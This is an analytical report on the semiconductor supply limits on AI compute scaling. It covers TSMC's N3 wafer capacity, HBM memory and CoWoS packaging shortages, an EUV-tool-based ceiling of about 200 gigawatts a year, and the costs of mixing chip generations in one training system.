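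Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that TSMC couldn't increase output just by buying more machines, because it had no cleanroom space for them. They expected the company to fall short of demand for the next two years. The trade press article *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of 160,000–175,000 N3 wafers a month, which was not enough to fill every order.

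Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei recalling that he asked the cloud companies whether they would have enough power for all their planned data centres. They replied that they had started working on power five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

TSMC has since raised its spending repeatedly. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company spent $40.9 billion in 2025, planned in January to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, and later raised that budget to $60–64 billion, which it left unchanged in October. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To meet the budget, it must spend at least $19 billion in the last three months of the year, compared with $13.8 billion in the third quarter.

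For the years after that, TSMC says only that capex from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than in the previous three years. Outside forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, and UBS expects $90 billion. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) gives these forecasts and a Chinese transcript of the October call, in which Wei said TSMC was expanding at an unprecedented pace, with nearly 20 plants under construction. Thirteen of the planned plants are in Taiwan and five or six are abroad. The count includes packaging plants, so it overstates the number of new fabs.

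TSMC normally adds no capacity to a node once it has reached its planned size. It has made an exception for N3, and the table shows the new fabs. The last column adds Wei's one to two years of ramp to the start date of volume production.

| New N3 fab | State in October 2026 | Volume production starts | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | on schedule | first half of 2027 | first half of 2028 to first half of 2029 |
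| Second fab in Arizona | TSMC is installing machines | third quarter of 2027 | third quarter of 2028 to third quarter of 2029 |
| Additional fab in Tainan | announced in October | first half of 2028 | first half of 2029 to first half of 2030 |
| Second fab in Japan | on schedule | 2028 | 2029 to 2030 |

The additional fab in Tainan should start production within 20 months of its announcement, slightly less than the average for Taiwan in VerWey's data. Either TSMC had begun the work earlier or it had a suitable site or building ready. A company can shorten the wait by building a fab's shell, which is a modest share of the total cost, before it knows exactly what it will make there. TSMC started building its fab in Japan before deciding which node it would use, and in December 2025 Patel and colleagues still expected an older node.

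TSMC is also building for the nodes after N3. Its third Arizona fab could contribute from 2028 at the earliest, according to the Taiwanese magazine article *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). In July, the company committed a further $100 billion to Arizona for at least four more plants, but their timing will depend on demand, according to a summary of the earnings call in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

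Supply may still not catch up with demand. In October, Wei said that the gap was still large and that customers kept raising their orders even as TSMC expanded. He couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. He had sounded more hopeful in June, when he said that supply and demand would eventually balance, though he also said that TSMC was short of chipmaking machines (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

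The gap between supply and demand could also close because demand weakens. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading firm eToro, warned that chipmakers would quickly be affected if funding costs, or a decision by AI labs to slow down, led the biggest buyers to pace their spending. TSMC would then own new fabs without enough orders to fill them, which its planning is meant to avoid.

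TSMC's long-term forecast roughly indicates how much growth it is building for. In January 2026, it expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. At that rate, revenue would grow about 2.5-fold every two years, while the cost of the largest training systems has been rising about sixfold every two years. In July, TSMC said that AI was growing faster than it had forecast, but gave no new number. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it also rises when TSMC raises prices. Still, unless growth is far higher than the January forecast, a single buyer could keep increasing its spending at the old pace only by taking a growing share of TSMC's output.

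### Taking wafers from phones and older nodes

Until new fabs open, AI companies can get more N3 wafers only if other customers give some up. Chiam and colleagues expected phone chips to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. They calculated that if TSMC gave 5% of those to accelerators, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. With 25%, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs.

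At Nesov's figure of 580,000 Rubin compute dies per gigawatt, 700,000 GPUs would use about 1.2 gigawatts if each GPU has one die, or 2.4 gigawatts if each has two. Even the extreme case adds less than a quarter of the 11 gigawatts that Nesov assigns to a 2031 model, and the whole industry would have to share that capacity. The extra dies would also need memory and packaging.

Wafers now used for phones may also be hard to free up. Chiam and colleagues expected expensive memory to reduce phone sales by a low double-digit percentage in 2026. But the phones that use TSMC's most advanced nodes are expensive models, whose buyers are less sensitive to price. Wei said in April that high-end models were still doing well, and TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter.

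Much of the shift to AI chips is happening anyway. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips, including processors and network chips, take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Phone makers are moving their new designs to N2, and any that stay on N3 may not get all the wafers they want. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC gives AI customers clear priority because they bring in most of its growth, though TSMC says it does not "play favorites".

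This source of growth runs out quickly. If N3 output stayed constant, the rise in AI's share from 60% to 86% would multiply the wafers available to AI by about 1.4. Taking the remaining 14% would add only another sixth. The spare capacity that a reader of Nesov's post counted on in early 2025 will mostly be gone, at least on N3, by the end of 2027.

AI companies could repeat the process on N2, where phones are again among the first products. But phones are becoming a smaller part of TSMC's business. In the third quarter of 2026 they brought in 21% of its revenue, compared with 68% for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. If all phone revenue shifted to high-performance computing, that category would grow by less than a third.

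Nvidia still expected to ship more Blackwell than Rubin in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues, so the older N5 family remains an important source of AI chips. Using it for longer would reduce demand for N3, but each wafer would provide less computing power. By Nesov's figures, a Rubin die performs 3.5 times as many FP8 operations per second as a Blackwell die, and about 1.6 times as many in BF16. The dies are similar in size, so the ratios are roughly the same for whole wafers.

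TSMC is converting N5 machines in Tainan to make N3 wafers. It also lets its N7 (the node before N5), N5 and N3 fabs do some of each other's work. Chiam and colleagues expected such measures to push N3 output slightly above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Conversion is the fastest option because it needs no new building, but each converted machine leaves one fewer for N5. TSMC hasn't said how much output it gains this way. It announced three new fabs in April and a fourth in October, which suggests that conversion falls well short of meeting customer demand.

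### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Only Samsung and Intel come close to TSMC in advanced manufacturing, and both have won some business because of the shortage. Samsung will make Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, alongside TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's supply chain for data centres. The US government backs Intel, which gives American chip designers a political reason to use it.

Neither company is likely to change the total much by 2028. Patel and colleagues estimate that Taiwan has over 90% of the world's capacity for advanced nodes, so even if every advanced fab elsewhere doubled its output, world supply would rise by less than a tenth. Yield losses would reduce the gain further. Sohail puts the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process at about 60%, and by the simple model above, large accelerator dies would have lower yields than small ones.

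A designer also can't send the same chip design to another manufacturer. Engineers have to redo much of the design for the new process and test it again, and even TSMC's existing customers start work two to three years ahead. An AI company that chose Samsung or Intel for a new accelerator in late 2026 would probably get large volumes in 2029.

Intel could help sooner by making the PC processors for which it now buys N3 wafers from TSMC. That would free those wafers, but the gain would be small because phones and PCs together should use only about a seventh of N3 output by 2027.

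Wei has called Intel a formidable competitor, but in June he dismissed Samsung's aim of catching up with TSMC within ten years as a "pipe dream", saying that Samsung had set the same goal 20 years earlier.

The most ambitious plan for new supply is Terafab, a chipmaking project that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started. When analysts asked about it in April, Wei cited his rule about building and ramp times. By October, TSMC was in talks with the project about using its capacity. Wei said that several forms of cooperation were possible, but that TSMC would have to run any plant. TSMC has also sent a team to assess sites in Texas.

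The talks have produced no agreed volume or date, so nobody can say how many wafers Terafab would add. But Wei's rule gives a rough schedule. If construction began at the start of 2027, the first wafers would come in 2029 or early 2030, and full output between early 2030 and early 2032. Given American building times, the later dates are more likely. If TSMC ran the plant, it could copy a process it had already perfected in Taiwan, as it did in Arizona, and would probably reach good yields much sooner than a newcomer.

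But some of that output would replace what other projects could have produced. TSMC can send only so many experienced engineers abroad, a limit that Patel and colleagues raised when they considered a fab in the United Arab Emirates, and every new fab needs the same scarce machines. Musk's money could pay for another building and make TSMC more confident in demand, but the plant would still require engineers and machines that TSMC needs for its own expansion.

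## Which other inputs limit output: lithography tools, memory or packaging?

The scarcest input sets how many accelerators the industry can finish. If each accelerator takes fixed amounts of logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging, then

accelerators made = the smallest value, across all inputs, of (supply of the input ÷ amount needed per accelerator)

The scarcest input has changed several times since 2023. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel attributes the changes to differences in lead times. He says companies can relieve shortages of data centres and packaging fairly quickly, because a data centre takes less than a year to build and packaging is much simpler than making chips. Fabs take two to three years, and the supply of machines to fill them is even harder to expand. The limit therefore moves towards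 the suppliers that are slowest to increase production. Patel expects it to reach ASML, the only maker of EUV tools, in 2028 or 2029.

### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025

Epoch AI estimates how much of each input Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025, starting with the number of accelerators each company sold, which it infers from financial filings and analyst reports. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, including 600,000–700,000 that Nvidia could not ship to China after the United States tightened its export rules. It then works out when the factories used each input, since they often used the wafers and memory for a chip in the quarter before it was sold.

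Next, it converts chips into materials. For logic wafers, the formula is

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The packaging yield matters because a failed package also ruins the good dies and memory inside it.

Finally, Epoch AI divides these amounts by world supply, which it also estimates. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from the N3 and N5 nodes by a likely price per wafer, about $20,000 for N3, and adds roughly a tenth for other manufacturers. For HBM, it uses the market's size in dollars, which the memory maker Micron put at $35 billion in 2025. For CoWoS, it relies on analysts' reports of capacity.

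The four companies used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a fuller version that assumes a shorter delay between logic wafer and sale, gives 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. The gap between logic and the other two inputs is much larger than the difference between the versions.

Hardly anyone except AI companies buys HBM or CoWoS, so AI's high share of either doesn't prove a shortage. The share does show whether more supply could come from other buyers. In 2025, a chip designer could get more logic wafers by outbidding a phone maker, but mostly had to wait for new capacity to get more HBM.

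The quarterly estimates show the limit moving from packaging to memory. The four companies used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025 and 83–86% for the rest of that year. Their share of HBM rose from about 64% in late 2024 to 97% in late 2025. Part of the rise came from American export controls, which shut Chinese buyers out of the market, and the rest came from newer chips that carry more HBM. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, while its B300, a late Blackwell model, has 288. HBM made up 60% of the $52 billion that the four companies spent on chip components in 2025.

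### How logic became scarce

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* described logic as the softer constraint of the previous two years. Epoch AI expected logic to become a more serious constraint as Rubin moved to N3, but the shortage of N3 wafers had already started. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI chips would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026.

The 12% and 60% estimates of AI's share of logic wafers measure different things, so the gap between them is not one year's growth. Epoch AI's 12% counts only accelerators, as a share of N3 and N5 output combined. The 60% from Chiam and colleagues also includes processors and network chips, and is a share of N3 output alone. Still, the move from N5 to N3 did make wafers harder to get. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world made about 2.4 million N5-class wafers in 2025 but only 1.4 million N3-class wafers,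 so an order that fit easily into N5 output takes up a much larger share of N3 output.

The shortage affected some chip designers more than others. According to Patel, Nvidia placed large orders early and was willing to make them non-cancellable. Google secured a sudden, large increase in the third quarter of 2025, much of it for chips to sell to Anthropic. When demand for Google's own models then jumped, Google asked TSMC for still more, but TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. Patel based this account on wafer orders and data centre plans, and he admits that it is partly his own interpretation. If he is right, an AI company's access to chips in a given year depends heavily on what its supplier ordered a year or more earlier.

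### Memory

HBM is DRAM, the kind of memory PCs use, built in stacks of dies that deliver data much faster. But a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. The vertical connections through the stack and a much wider interface take up space on each die, and one bad die or joint can ruin a whole stack. Memory makers therefore have to give up three or four gigabytes for phones, PCs and ordinary servers to make one more gigabyte of HBM.

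Designers could connect ordinary DRAM to their accelerators instead and get far more memory from each wafer. Patel objects that the accelerator would then spend much of its time waiting. Memory connects along the edge of the chip, where space is limited, and the rate at which it delivers data is

bytes per second = connections × transfers per second ÷ 8

A stack of HBM4, the memory used in Rubin, has 2,048 connections, each making about 10 billion transfers a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes per second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge has 64 to 128 connections at about 8 billion transfers a second, for a total of 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, which is 20 to 40 times slower.

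The shortage goes back to a slump in 2023, when memory makers were losing money. Patel says that they built no new fabs for three to four years. Demand grew as AI models began to work with longer texts, which takes more memory, but prices took about a year to reflect it. The makers then needed another three to six months to start building, so they, like TSMC, lost a lot of time. Because new fabs take about two years to build, Patel expects no meaningful space for more memory tools until late 2027 or 2028.

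In the meantime, memory makers are trying to produce more in existing buildings. Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to increase production in their own fabs. ASML (2026) said on its July investor call that its DRAM customers were adding meaningful capacity in 2026 and planned several very large fabs that would open in phases. It expected its sales of machines to memory makers to grow by more than 75% that year.

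Epoch AI expects high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to remain in short supply through 2027. All three makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV tools. The shortage could easily last into 2028, since a fab that opens in late 2027 will need time to reach full output.

Falling sales of phones and PCs could free up memory sooner. Patel says consumer devices still use more than half of all memory, and expects phone sales to drop from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Chiam and colleagues expected a much smaller drop in 2026, by a low double-digit percentage. Even if Patel is right, phones' total memory use would fall by less than their sales, because sales would drop most for cheap phones, which contain less memory.

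### Packaging

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI uses these analyst estimates, to which the table adds the growth between the midpoints.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, far more than any new fab could have added to the supply of logic wafers in that time. As a result, the four designers' share fell from 99% to about 84% during 2025. Epoch AI also cites industry reports that stocks built up in mid-2025 for the older version of CoWoS, used for Hopper chips and Google's TPUs. Supply of the version used for Blackwell stayed tight.

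Epoch AI warns against treating the remaining 16% as spare capacity, because some of it went to designers outside the four and some may be estimation error. The gap narrowed in 2025, but these data can't show that it closed. In March 2026, Patel said that CoWoS had been a bottleneck in earlier years and that the current bottlenecks were memory and logic wafers.

Packaging capacity could run short again. It is growing more slowly each year, and Nvidia plans to put four compute dies in one Rubin Ultra package, twice as many as in Blackwell. Larger packages take up more of each CoWoS wafer. But TSMC has doubled CoWoS capacity within a year before, so a new shortage would probably delay a large training system much less than a lack of fabs would.

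### What a gigawatt of Rubin takes

Patel gives the materials needed for one gigawatt of data centre capacity with Rubin chips. The other two columns scale Patel's figures to the 11 gigawatts Nesov assigns to a 2031 model and to 50 gigawatts, the largest system Nesov links to a trillion dollars of revenue. Systems of that size would use later chips, so these columns show only the rough scale of the materials needed.

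| Input | 1 GW | 11 GW | 50 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 55,000 | 605,000 | 2.75 million |
| N5 wafers | 6,000 | 66,000 | 300,000 |
| DRAM wafers | 170,000 | 1.9 million | 8.5 million |
| EUV tools working for a year | 3.5 | 39 | 175 |

TSMC's reported N3 output of 160,000–175,000 wafers a month is about 2 million a year. If all of it went into Rubin systems, it would be enough for 35–38 gigawatts. AI's 2026 share of that output, just under 60%, would be enough for a little over 20 gigawatts. A 50-gigawatt system would use more than a year of TSMC's entire current N3 output.

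Patel's figure of about 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt may be too high. Nesov puts 580,000 Rubin compute dies in a gigawatt. About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so at the 45% yield used in the last section's example, the compute dies would need only about 21,000 wafers. The processors and network chips in the racks also use N3, but they would have to use the other 34,000 wafers, which seems a lot. However, Chiam and colleagues expected 700,000 more Rubin GPUs to take about 109,000 wafers. If each GPU has two dies, that implies about 45,000 wafers per gigawatt, which is much closer to Patel's figure.

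### The 200-gigawatt ceiling

To print one layer of a chip, a fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light onto it through a stencil called a mask. An N3 wafer goes through this about 70 times, and about 20 of those passes need an EUV tool. Patel derives the number of tools per gigawatt from these passes:

passes for N3 wafers = 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million

passes for all wafers, including N5 and DRAM ≈ 2 million

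passes per tool per year = 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime ≈ 590,000

tools per gigawatt per year = 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to three and a half. N5 wafers can account for only a small part of the remaining 0.9 million passes, so memory uses around 40% of the total. A DRAM wafer needs only about five EUV passes, but a gigawatt requires three times as many DRAM wafers as N3 wafers.

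He then estimates how many tools there will be. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700:

700 tools ÷ 3.5 tools per gigawatt = 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year

The 200 gigawatts is a limit on how much the industry can make in a year. The total in use could be several times larger, because chips last for years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week in 2030, and Patel notes that this would take only about a quarter of that year's limit.

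The largest assumption is that every tool serves AI, which Patel himself says won't happen. Phones, PCs, cars and ordinary servers also need advanced chips and memory. If half of the tools kept serving those products, the ceiling would be 100 gigawatts. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects American data centres to add in 2026 would occupy 70 tools, or about a quarter of those in use. The true number is uncertain because many of the chips are Blackwells, which need different wafers. Even so, to reach the full ceiling, AI would have to go from using a modest share of the tools to using all of them by 2030.

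Those tools would also have to be in the right fabs. By Patel's numbers, about 60% of the passes would have to be in logic fabs and 40% in memory fabs, and a company can't quickly turn one kind of fab into the other. ASML's recent sales are close to this split. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), logic makers bought 54% of ASML's equipment by value in the third quarter and memory makers bought 46%.

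The speed of the tools is hard to check. Patel assumes 75 wafers an hour, but ASML rates its current model at 230. At the rated speed, a gigawatt would need only 1.1 tools in his formula, and the ceiling would rise above 600 gigawatts. Fabs can't reach that speed because they often expose a wafer for longer than ASML's rating assumes, and many of their tools are older and slower. But Patel doesn't explain how he arrived at 75, and a realistic average of 100 would raise the ceiling to about 270 gigawatts.

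He also counts all 700 tools as if they worked for the whole of 2030. ASML will deliver about 100 of them during that year, and each takes months to install, so output would reach 200 gigawatts in 2031 at the earliest.

New manufacturing methods could raise or lower the limit on output. ASML says that memory makers are replacing several passes on older machines with one EUV pass, so each DRAM wafer will need more EUV time. Memory makers hope to later stack DRAM cells in many layers, which would give far more bits per pass. Patel thinks this will very likely happen around the end of the decade or early in the next.

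Chipmakers could also avoid EUV altogether. The first 7-nanometre fabs used only deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older and more plentiful technology, and Patel's interviewer suggested that such fabs might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts. Patel agreed that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but thought it unlikely. Designers would have to spread each job over more chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. He also saw very little chance of a simple replacement for EUV by 2030. He thought China might have working EUV tools by then but would not yet make them in quantity.

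If the ceiling is roughly right, its effect on the date of Nesov's next step depends mainly on how much of the 200 gigawatts one company could buy for a single system.

### Why ASML and Zeiss expand slowly

Money is not the main obstacle to getting more EUV tools. Patel puts the cost of the 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt of data centre capacity at about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. An AI company could pay several times the normal price for the tools without adding much to the total cost.

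EUV lithography tools are difficult to make. ASML builds the light source in San Diego and the mask stage in Connecticut. The wafer stage comes from Europe, and the German company Zeiss supplies the optics. Inside the light source, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times to make it give off EUV light. During printing, the mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at up to nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet they must stay aligned to within a few nanometres. ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, sends it to the customer on several planes, then reassembles and retests it.

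Zeiss may be the hardest part of this chain to speed up. EUV light doesn't pass through glass, so the tool steers it with mirrors, each coated with many extremely thin layers. A small flaw in a layer or in the mirror's curve can spoil the image. Patel thinks each tool has about 18 mirrors. At 65 tools a year, that makes about 1,200 mirrors, too few for ordinary mass production. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work. Their skills are rare, so Zeiss would have to train new specialists before it could make many more mirrors.

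ASML and Zeiss also had little reason to hurry. Chip equipment makers have lived through many booms and busts, and Patel says they did not believe forecasts of hundreds of gigawatts. The caution adds up along the supply chain. If AI companies want a certain number of chips, Nvidia orders somewhat fewer and its suppliers plan for fewer still. Each of ASML's more than 10,000 direct and indirect suppliers has to decide whether to expand.

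The evidence since March supports Patel's point about difficulty more than his point about ASML's caution. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV tools in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and plans to ship about 65 in 2026, which is a large one-year increase for such a complex machine. In July, ASML still aimed to raise output within its existing cleanrooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), so part of the increase may have come from underused space, and further growth may be harder.

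ASML also has a stronger incentive to add capacity than it did before. Patel said that ASML had never raised prices by more than the improvement in its tools. By October, it had finished talks with its main customers about "value-based" pricing, which should begin to raise its income in 2027 and have its full effect from 2028. Earning more from each tool would let ASML risk more money on new capacity.

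### ASML's plans compared with Patel's path

ASML has raised its plans twice since Patel's interview. In the spring, it planned for at least 60 standard EUV tools in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027 (MarketBeat, *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). In its July results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 and planned 30% more for 2027, but was only "investigating" another 30% for 2028. These increases would give about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

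In October, ASML concluded that this would not be enough. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in a results interview that customers expected their own supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028, and that some already wanted to order tools for 2029 and 2030 (*ASML Holding NV*, 2026). ASML is now looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% (RTTNews, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026), but it has set no new target.

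Patel gave figures only for 2026, 2027 and 2030. Assuming steady growth between 2027 and 2030, his figures imply 70, 80, 87, 93 and 100 tools a year, or 430 over the five years. To reach 700, chipmakers must have started 2026 with about 270, which is within his range. The table uses this starting number and 3.5 tools per gigawatt throughout.

| Path for ASML's output | Tools made 2026–2030 | Total at the end of 2030 | Ceiling per year |
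|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's path | 430 | 700 | 200 GW |
| 85 in 2027, then no further growth | 405 | 675 | 193 GW |
| 110 in 2028, then no further growth | 480 | 750 | 214 GW |
| 30% more every year to 2030 | 588 | 858 | 245 GW |

ASML's yearly output would therefore pass Patel's figure in 2027 and, if the increase for 2028 goes ahead, reach a level that year that he did not expect until about 2030. But the ceiling depends on all the tools that chipmakers own, including those they bought years ago, so the extra tools would raise it by only 7%. Even growth of 30% every year would raise it by less than a quarter, and ASML has announced no such growth for 2029 or 2030.

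Faster tools may add more. ASML's next model, due in 2027, should process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, though ASML will ship only small quantities that year. MarketBeat reports that the company has also shown a stronger light source, which should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031. Patel left such improvements out of his calculation to keep it simple. If the average tool in use became 13% faster, as the step from 230 to 260 would make it, the ceiling of 214 gigawatts would rise to about 242. That is nearly as much as if output grew 30% every year.

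ASML can also upgrade tools that chipmakers already own. This is the quickest way to add capacity, because the tools stay in place and the fab needs no extra cleanroom. Income from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than ASML had forecast, and chief financial officer Roger Dassen attributed the difference mainly to upgrades. He did not say how many more wafers the upgrades allow customers to make.

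Patel expected cleanrooms to be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and EUV tools only after that. The October results suggest that tools may start to limit production earlier, since ASML doesn't expect to meet demand fully even in 2027. Wei's remark in June that TSMC was short of machines also suggests this. But chipmakers who fear a shortage have a reason to order early, so unfilled orders may overstate how many tools they could install in 2027.

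ASML needs new buildings for a larger increase. It began a major expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026, and CNA (2026) reports that the first phase should be complete in 2029. Tools from the new site will take months to test, ship and install, so few are likely to print chips before 2030. Any increase for 2027 and 2028 has to come from ASML's and its suppliers' existing sites.

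## Why would one system need chips of one generation, and what delay does that add?

A company could get around the limits on yearly chip output by collecting accelerators for several years, if it could train one model on all of them. Nesov assumes the next large system will instead use chips of a single generation, but his comment doesn't explain why.

Companies have mostly trained their largest models in one system with chips of one generation. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind research post, describes this traditional method as a tightly coupled system of identical chips that must stay almost perfectly synchronised.

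### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

Pretraining is a long series of steps. In each one, the system runs a batch of text through the model, works out how each parameter should change to improve the predictions, and makes the changes. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, many groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and process different parts of the batch. They then average their proposed changes, so that all copies stay the same. No group can start the next step until it has the average, so roughly

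time per step = time of the slowest group + time to exchange results

According to the figures in *Slowdown After 2028*, a Blackwell package is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in BF16. If the two split each training step's text equally, the Blackwell is idle for 60% of the step. The pair then does twice the work of one H100, which is less than the Blackwell would do alone.

Engineers can avoid this by giving the Blackwell 2.5 times as much text. Both chips then finish together, and the pair does 3.5 times the work of one H100. But the right ratio depends on the number format. For example, Rubin's speed relative to Blackwell is about twice as high in FP8 as in BF16. Training runs often use shorter formats for some operations and longer ones for others, so a split that lets both chips finish one part of the work together can leave one of them waiting during another part.

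The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers also divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. In tensor parallelism, several chips split a single layer and must repeatedly combine their results, which works well only over the fast links inside a scale-up domain.

These domains have become much larger. An H100 server has 8 chips and 640 gigabytes of HBM, a GB200 rack (Blackwell) has 72 packages and 14 terabytes, and a Rubin Ultra rack should have 144 packages and 110 terabytes. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov expects a 2028 model to have 240 trillion parameters, which take up 120 terabytes at 4 bits each. That is slightly more than the memory of one Rubin Ultra rack, about nine GB200 racks or nearly 190 H100 servers. Training needs several times as much memory,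 because the chips also store intermediate results and proposed changes to the parameters. A way of dividing the model that works well on one generation can therefore work poorly on another.

### What mixing chips costs

Training on mixed chips is still possible. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1,024 chips of four different designs. They connected the chips in a pipeline and used a search program to decide how many layers each type should hold. The mixed system performed up to 16% better than their baseline, which used one type of chip.

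That gain probably won't carry over to mixing Nvidia's generations. Tang and colleagues describe one chip that has 96 gigabytes of memory but performs only 182 trillion operations per second, and another that has 32 gigabytes but performs 512 trillion. Because one is stronger in memory and the other in speed, they may work better together than apart. A newer chip from the same maker is usually better at both, so the older one adds little except extra capacity.

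On the other hand, chips from one maker share the same software, which removes the problem that different makers' chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Tang and colleagues, who had to solve this problem, trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chips. The training error differed from that on an Nvidia A100 by an average of 0.4% to 1.2%, and they accepted any difference below 1.5%.

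The loss from mixing can be small. *HetCCL* (2026) describes software that lets chips from different makers exchange results directly. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, replacing one of two Nvidia servers with another maker's server made each training step 7.6% longer. Four mixed servers processed 56% more text than two Nvidia servers, whereas perfect scaling would have given 100% more. Some of that shortfall would occur even without mixing, because larger systems spend more time exchanging results.

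A bad split slows training much more. *Poseidon* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier planning programs on a system with 16 chips each of two types. The programs' splits made training take up to 1.47 and 1.91 times as long as the best split, which the paper found by trying every possibility. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the number of chip types, so nobody can try them all on a large system. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that simulates the order of operations and abandons unpromising splits early. With it, models trained up to 2.76 times as fast as with earlier systems. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from poor planning, which better software can fix.

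These experiments are far smaller than the systems in the forecast. A single gigawatt of Rubin has more than 500 times as many compute dies as Tang and colleagues had chips. People who mix chips also have different reasons for doing so than a leading AI company would have. Guo (2025) writes in *Zorse* that GPUs are too scarce and expensive for many organisations to build a system from one kind, so they pool whatever they have.

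A rich AI company can make better use of its old chips by serving customers with them. Each request needs only a small group of chips, and the groups don't have to keep pace with one another. Patel said in March 2026 that AI labs had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to deploy over five years. At such prices, moving H100s into a training run where they add little would lose a company a lot of money. Using a single generation is therefore a strong economic preference, which a company could abandon if new chips were scarce enough.

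### How long a generation takes to arrive

Nesov argues that factories and construction crews can't make and install all the chips, memory, racks and cooling for a new system at once, so they spread the work over months, or up to about two years if the variants are similar enough to share most steps. Nvidia's GB200 rack came out in 2024, but the first gigawatt sites that use it weren't ready until 2026. Nvidia has announced Rubin Ultra for 2027, and Nesov expects most of it to be running in 2029, or perhaps late 2028.

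His newer model-size estimates are based on a shorter lag, with enough of each system in place about a year after release. Patel's schedule for the standard Rubin is similar, with first shipments in 2026 and very high volume in 2027. A lag of one to two years covers both accounts. Part of the lag depends on the starting date chosen, since Nesov notes that Nvidia has to announce products early for its outside customers, while Google can wait longer.

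Nesov points out that the first fifth of the new systems is ready well before the rest. When each generation's build-out is much larger than the last, that fifth can match most of the old hardware. A company can then begin training on the new chips before most of them arrive, though not at full size.

A company has to get enough chips for its largest system from one generation's production window, while competing with other buyers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that AI labs may have to share TSMC's chips, so TSMC must make even more. Patel thought in March that OpenAI would have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell GPUs deployed in 2026. Nvidia may not want one buyer to have much more than that. Patel's interviewer suggested that Nvidia supplies many small cloud companies so that no single customer controls most of the compute.

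A chip generation that moves to a new process node also starts with fewer wafers. Nesov expects Feynman to use A16, a TSMC node that follows N2. N2 production is growing quickly. Sohail cites a possible 140,000 wafers a month within a year of N2's introduction, or 80% of N3's reported peak. But phone chips will take many of those wafers at first.

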